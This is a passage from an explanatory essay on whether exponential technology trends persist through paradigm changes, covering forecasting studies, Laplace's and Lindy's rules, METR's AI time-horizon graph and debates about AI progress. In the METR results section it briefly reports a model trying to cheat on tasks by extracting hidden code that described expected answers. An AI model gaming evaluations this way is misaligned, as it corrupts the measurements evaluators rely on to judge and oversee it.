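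Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but beyond 11 years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They had few long series to check this with, but we would expect such a pattern if exponential trends gradually weaken.

They also found that faster trends are less predictable. The typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing was the extreme case, with a drift of −0.84 and shocks of 0.83. A new generation of sequencing machines caused much of this variation, pushing the cost far below its old trend. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 a year later. Progress then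 slowed, and between 2015 and 2022 the cost took about five years to halve.

These studies are good evidence that an exponential trend in cost often continues for another 10 or 20 years. They are much weaker evidence about paradigm succession, because most of the series are too short to include many changes of method, and more than half of the 53 technologies are chemicals. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for research that extrapolated technology trends with quantitative methods. Only 25 of the 5,498 results met their criteria, and the review found no generally accepted best forecasting method.

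### Trends that people notice because they lasted

People notice long exponential trends because they have lasted. Suppose that 1,000 technologies start improving exponentially and that each trend has an even chance of surviving each decade. After 50 years, about 31 trends are left. A book about only those 31 would make exponential growth look like a law of nature, but each trend would still have only an even chance of surviving the next decade.

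The statistical studies have a milder form of this problem. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to collect data on a technology that is doing well. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear power, whose costs had been rising. This made sense for their purpose, but they chose which to drop by looking at each technology's whole history. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would go on improving, so real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse than their tests suggest.

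Another difficulty is that people usually decide what counts as a paradigm in hindsight. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the growth of genetic data, describes long trends such as Moore's law as several S-curves added together. This is reasonable, but almost any long trend can be divided this way. Strong focusing, for example, could count as a new kind of accelerator or as an improvement to the synchrotron.

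Failed successors, however, tend to be left out of histories of technology. The supersonic airliner and the Super Collider might now appear in textbooks as the next stage of their trends if Congress had funded them. To know how often succession works, we would need a list of all the technologies that approached a ceiling, made before anyone knew what happened next, and nobody seems to have made one.

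### Laplace's rule and the next handover

Without such a list, the simplest way to turn Kurzweil's four handovers into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 5/6 for the next one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every handover succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that at first every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After four successes in four attempts, the probability density of p is 5p⁴. The chance that the next n handovers all succeed is therefore

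∫₀¹ 5p⁴ · pⁿ dp = 5 / (5 + n)

The chance falls to one half for the next five in a row and one fifth for the next 20. It approaches zero as the run gets longer, so even on this optimistic evidence the rule gives no chance that succession continues forever.

The rule assumes that the trials are comparable. Replacing relays in a handful of experimental computers was a very different task from replacing silicon chips today, when a rival has to compete with a huge industry. It is also unclear which events count as trials. If relays and tubes started the exponential trend, as Nordhaus's figures suggest, only two later handovers continued it. And since integrated circuits still have no successor, one could count that as a failure. The results vary a good deal:

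| Assumption | Next handover succeeds | Next five all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes in four attempts | 83% | 50% |
| Only the two handovers since the 1940s count | 75% | 38% |
| Four successes, then one failure | 71% | 27% |
| Four successes, with values of p near 0 and 1 more likely at first | 90% | 68% |

The last row uses the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption. With so few cases, the choice of assumption affects the result almost as much as the evidence does.

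Laplace's rule also doesn't account for how people chose computing as the example. If every handover in each of 1,000 technologies had an even chance of success, about 62 of the technologies would have four successes in a row by luck. Applying the rule to any of those would give a 5/6 chance that the next handover succeeds, when the true chance is still one half.

In 1987 a physicist could have counted five times when a new type of accelerator replaced an older one, and used the same rule to give a sixth replacement a probability of 6/7. Almost 40 years later, no new type has replaced proton colliders at the highest energies. One failure doesn't prove that 6/7 was wrong, but the physicist would have learnt more by estimating the cost of the next ring and working out who might fund it.

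## The argument in forecasts of AI capabilities

AI forecasters now apply the argument to a much more recent trend, the growth in AI capabilities. In 2024, AI companies began training language models to reason through problems step by step. By some accounts, the gains from making models larger were slowing at about the same time. People who expect exponential progress to continue see this as one paradigm succeeding another. Much of the debate about whether this can happen again concerns a single graph.

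### METR's time horizon

The graph plots METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits this curve to them:

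p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against common misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

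METR's first report, in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold per year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Reasoning training on top of pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. For years, companies improved their models mainly by making them larger and pretraining them on more text. In reasoning training, a model works through problems in steps, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first major reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

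Ge and colleagues suggest that pretraining drove exponential growth until further scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the trend going. Whereas the transistor replaced an older technology, reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and improves it. It could therefore begin at the level that pretraining had already reached.

*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing that companies pay for. For example, a company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but it can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing.

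### The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted

Ge and colleagues' S-curve, with its inflection point on 6 June 2025, covers the leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, which METR had tested on 170 tasks. The three researchers then fitted a second model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" both vary with a model's release date, and "reasoning" is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When both follow S-curves, the inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the inflection point for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

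The table shows how closely each curve fits the data. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Fitted curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

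The single S-curve scores much better, but the test favours it. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises errors on a logarithmic scale. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models count for far more than the others. A curve that gives GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error, while an error of 15% for GPT-5 adds more than 400. The fit therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025.

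Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also say that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that someone still needs to check whether the two parts multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

METR had already rejected a logistic curve, because it saw no sign of slowing and because a ceiling estimated from early data is as unreliable as Verhulst's ceiling for the population of Belgium.

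### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues support their forecast with a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects. They take k components, each following a logistic curve σ that rises from 0 to 1, space the inflection points a distance α apart (with α at least 2), and multiply the components together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

They prove that this product goes through three phases:

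- Up to time zero, it stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k.
- Between the first and last inflection points, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter and 1, so it has levelled off.

The middle phase is easier to understand through growth rates. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each logistic factor here grows at a rate of 1 − σ, which is nearly 1 well before its inflection point and nearly 0 well after it. The total growth rate is therefore roughly the number of factors that haven't yet levelled off. With four factors, it starts near 4 and falls by about 1 as each levels off, until it is nearly 0.

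Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point, but that the rate decays along the way. With four components, the doubling time has quadrupled by the time only one is still growing. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts to bend at the first inflection point, long before the last.

The theorem also assumes that every component is improving from the start. Taken literally, this means reasoning was growing exponentially for years before anyone trained a model to reason. The two-part model avoids this problem because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂ × reasoning, equals 1 until reasoning training begins. If a new factor like this arrived every T years and eventually multiplied ability by m, the average growth rate would be ln(m)/T, as for any chain of S-curves. Growth could then continue only if new factors kept arriving. Ge and colleagues leave open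 whether they will, and say that only knowledge of the field can answer this.

### METR's later results

The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has its inflection point in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve can hardly have been higher than that in June, and its ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours.

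METR published a horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Even the bottom of that interval is above the fitted ceiling. METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, published on 4 February, was half as long, so a model had probably passed the ceiling before the preprint appeared.

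Opus 4.6 also did much better than METR's original trend. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given about four hours in February 2026. The two-part forecast was still close to METR's exponential then, so it was also much too low.

METR's measurements then became less reliable as models began to solve most of its tasks. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January but noted that relatively few of them were beyond the newest models. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its curve-fitting had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting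 hidden code that described the expected answer.

Even the earlier results depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that METR had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 scored. Those models largely determine the inflection point that Ge and colleagues found. A commenter replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of data and on similar results with other sets of tasks. That is a good answer for the trend as a whole, but not for a bend that appears only in the last few points.

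The second half of 2026 is the first real test of the two-part forecast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau beginning in July.

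Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because no program can quickly check whether the result is good. The ceiling for reasoning training may therefore be much lower here than in coding or mathematics.

### Whether every tenfold increase is equally hard

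METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They gave each task a difficulty and each model an ability, which together determine the model's chance of success. They then estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that it never falls as human time increases.

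Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they held back some tasks and predicted the results, their method did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled each model's ability and plotted it directly, the points matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their doubts are about the future, because METR's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises with task length beyond that, horizons could rise rapidly while ability hardly improves. But if difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall even as ability keeps growing, so a future bend in the graph wouldn't necessarily mean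 that progress had slowed.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note, METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. With horizons doubling every four months, visual computer use would be about two years behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

Data from inside the companies are mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI and Google figures that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's graph suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Five months is a short period, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. But performance on real work is closer to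 what most people want to forecast than performance on tasks a program can score.

METR studied Anthropic and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. If so, AI is beginning to provide the extra research effort that chip makers could get only by hiring people. But the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

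### Alexander's case that progress would continue "at the same rate"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended trend forecasts in two essays in May 2026. In the first, he lists premature predictions that trends in solar power and birth rates would level off. He also argues that anyone who thinks AI will level off before it becomes dangerous should either explain what will stop it or accept that a trend nobody understands will probably last a good while longer.

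Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* then grants, for the sake of argument, that large language models (LLMs) can't reach human-level general intelligence. Alexander expects a new paradigm to begin "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". He argues that AI companies won't risk much on alternatives while making LLMs larger keeps improving them. If the improvement stops, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying ideas researchers have already proposed until one works. It took five years to get from the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into building larger systems. Companies now have huge data centres, so they could scale up a new method much faster.

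Early transistor computers were slower than the best tube machines, partly because nobody could yet make large numbers of fast, cheap transistors. A new AI method that ran on the chips already in data centres wouldn't face that delay.

But a new method would start at the level of language models only if it could build on them, as reasoning training did. A method that replaced them would have to start lower and catch up. The argument also doesn't explain why growth should continue at the same rate. Growth in METR's time horizon rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year when reasoning training arrived, and the next new method could instead lower it.

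Alexander's account of the companies' incentives is also a problem for his argument. If they neglect alternatives while language models are improving, fewer alternatives will be ready when the improvement stops. Computing had the transistor in time because Bell Laboratories had been looking for a replacement for the tube for its own reasons. AI would need researchers to be developing alternatives now, with much less money than the leading companies have.

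### AI winters and chess ratings

Similar arguments come up regularly in online forums. One critic asked why every breakthrough should arrive at the right moment to keep the curve exponential, since a series of S-curves could have flat stretches of any length between them. The critic gave the example of the "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, usually dated to about 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Someone else replied that the winters are hard to see in a graph of how well computers played chess.

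Chess programs could improve while investors were losing interest in AI, because they search through possible moves and faster computers let them search further ahead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during the second AI winter. So a loss of funding and enthusiasm doesn't always stop technical progress. But chess programs benefited from faster hardware more directly than most AI programs did, so they're weak evidence that other abilities improved as steadily.

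The person who started the discussion then clarified that progress needn't stay exactly exponential. They claimed only that people who study a trend's known causes often exaggerate the obstacles, because they don't account for solutions nobody has found yet. Engineers found ways past several of the limits that early forecasts predicted for chips, which supports this claim. But forecasters can no longer use this weaker claim to estimate how long a delay might last. Another participant asked how often simple extrapolation works across all kinds of trends, and nobody in the discussion could answer.

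### Researchers who think AI needs a new paradigm

Some researchers think language models lack something essential, no matter how much companies scale them up. Alexander cites Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but not a language model, while Marcus expects a combination of ideas from deep learning and something else.

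Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed a more specific argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes. By their account, he holds that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into one that keeps learning from its own experience. Companies normally stop changing a model's internal settings before releasing it, so it can use new information during a conversation but doesn't permanently learn from it. One commenter replied that models no longer learn only by imitation, because reinforcement learning also rewards them for correct answers. The commenter suspected that the real obstacle was cost, since every business would need its own copy of the model and would lose what that copy had learnt whenever it switched to a newer one.

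*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) also argues that AI lacks important abilities. It rejects the claim that businesses always adopt new technology slowly as an excuse for AI's limited use outside coding, but still predicts AGI within a decade or two.

If the missing ability is one that METR's tasks hardly measure, the horizon could keep growing exponentially without bringing AGI much closer. AGI would then require a new paradigm even though the trend on METR's graph had never slowed. In his second essay, Alexander tries to estimate how long a new paradigm might take to arrive, using the same rule as in his first.

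### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to guess how long shows would run.

The rule follows from a simple assumption. Suppose a trend will last L years in total and that we observe it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if L is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t/L is no more than t/(t + s). Therefore

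P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so t is seven. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance falls to one half when s is seven, so the median remaining life is seven years.

Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the mean is infinite. To get the mean, we add up the chance of survival over all future years. Up to year S this gives

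∫₀^S t/(t + s) ds = t × ln(1 + S/t)

which grows without limit as S increases. Very long lifespans are unlikely under this rule, but not unlikely enough to keep the mean finite.

The answer depends heavily on what one counts and when one thinks it began:

| What is counted | Start | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 75% |
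| The current era of scaling | 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
| Neural networks | 1950s | about 70 years | 3% | 7% |

A trend ends when its growth changes course, whereas a paradigm ends when something equally important replaces it. Alexander applies the rule to paradigms to estimate when a new one might arrive. The rule gives a 25% chance that it comes within t/3 years, which is three years for an advance as important as the transformer and about five for one as important as deep learning. He concludes that AGI could arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if it needs a new paradigm.

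But the same rule makes a long interruption quite likely. If language models stopped improving in 2028, there would be only an 18% chance that a successor as important as the transformer had arrived by then, and an even chance that it wouldn't arrive before 2035. Alexander expects a delay of a few months because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and companies would search much harder once progress stopped. These may be good reasons, but they are claims about how research works and don't follow from Lindy's law.

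The rule also fits poorly when a trend consumes a growing amount of resources. Suppose that AI progress will stop when total spending reaches some unknown limit, and that the total so far is equally likely to be any fraction of that limit. By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that progress stops before total spending doubles, which would take one year, not seven, if spending doubles every year. Both calculations appear to assume almost nothing, but one treats elapsed time as a random fraction of the whole and the other treats spending that way.

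Alexander recommends Lindy's law only to people who know nothing about what causes a trend, and says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand the process behind it. He reports that forecasters who study AI this way think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years, mainly by building more data centres. They are unsure whether AI systems that help to improve themselves could then make progress even faster.
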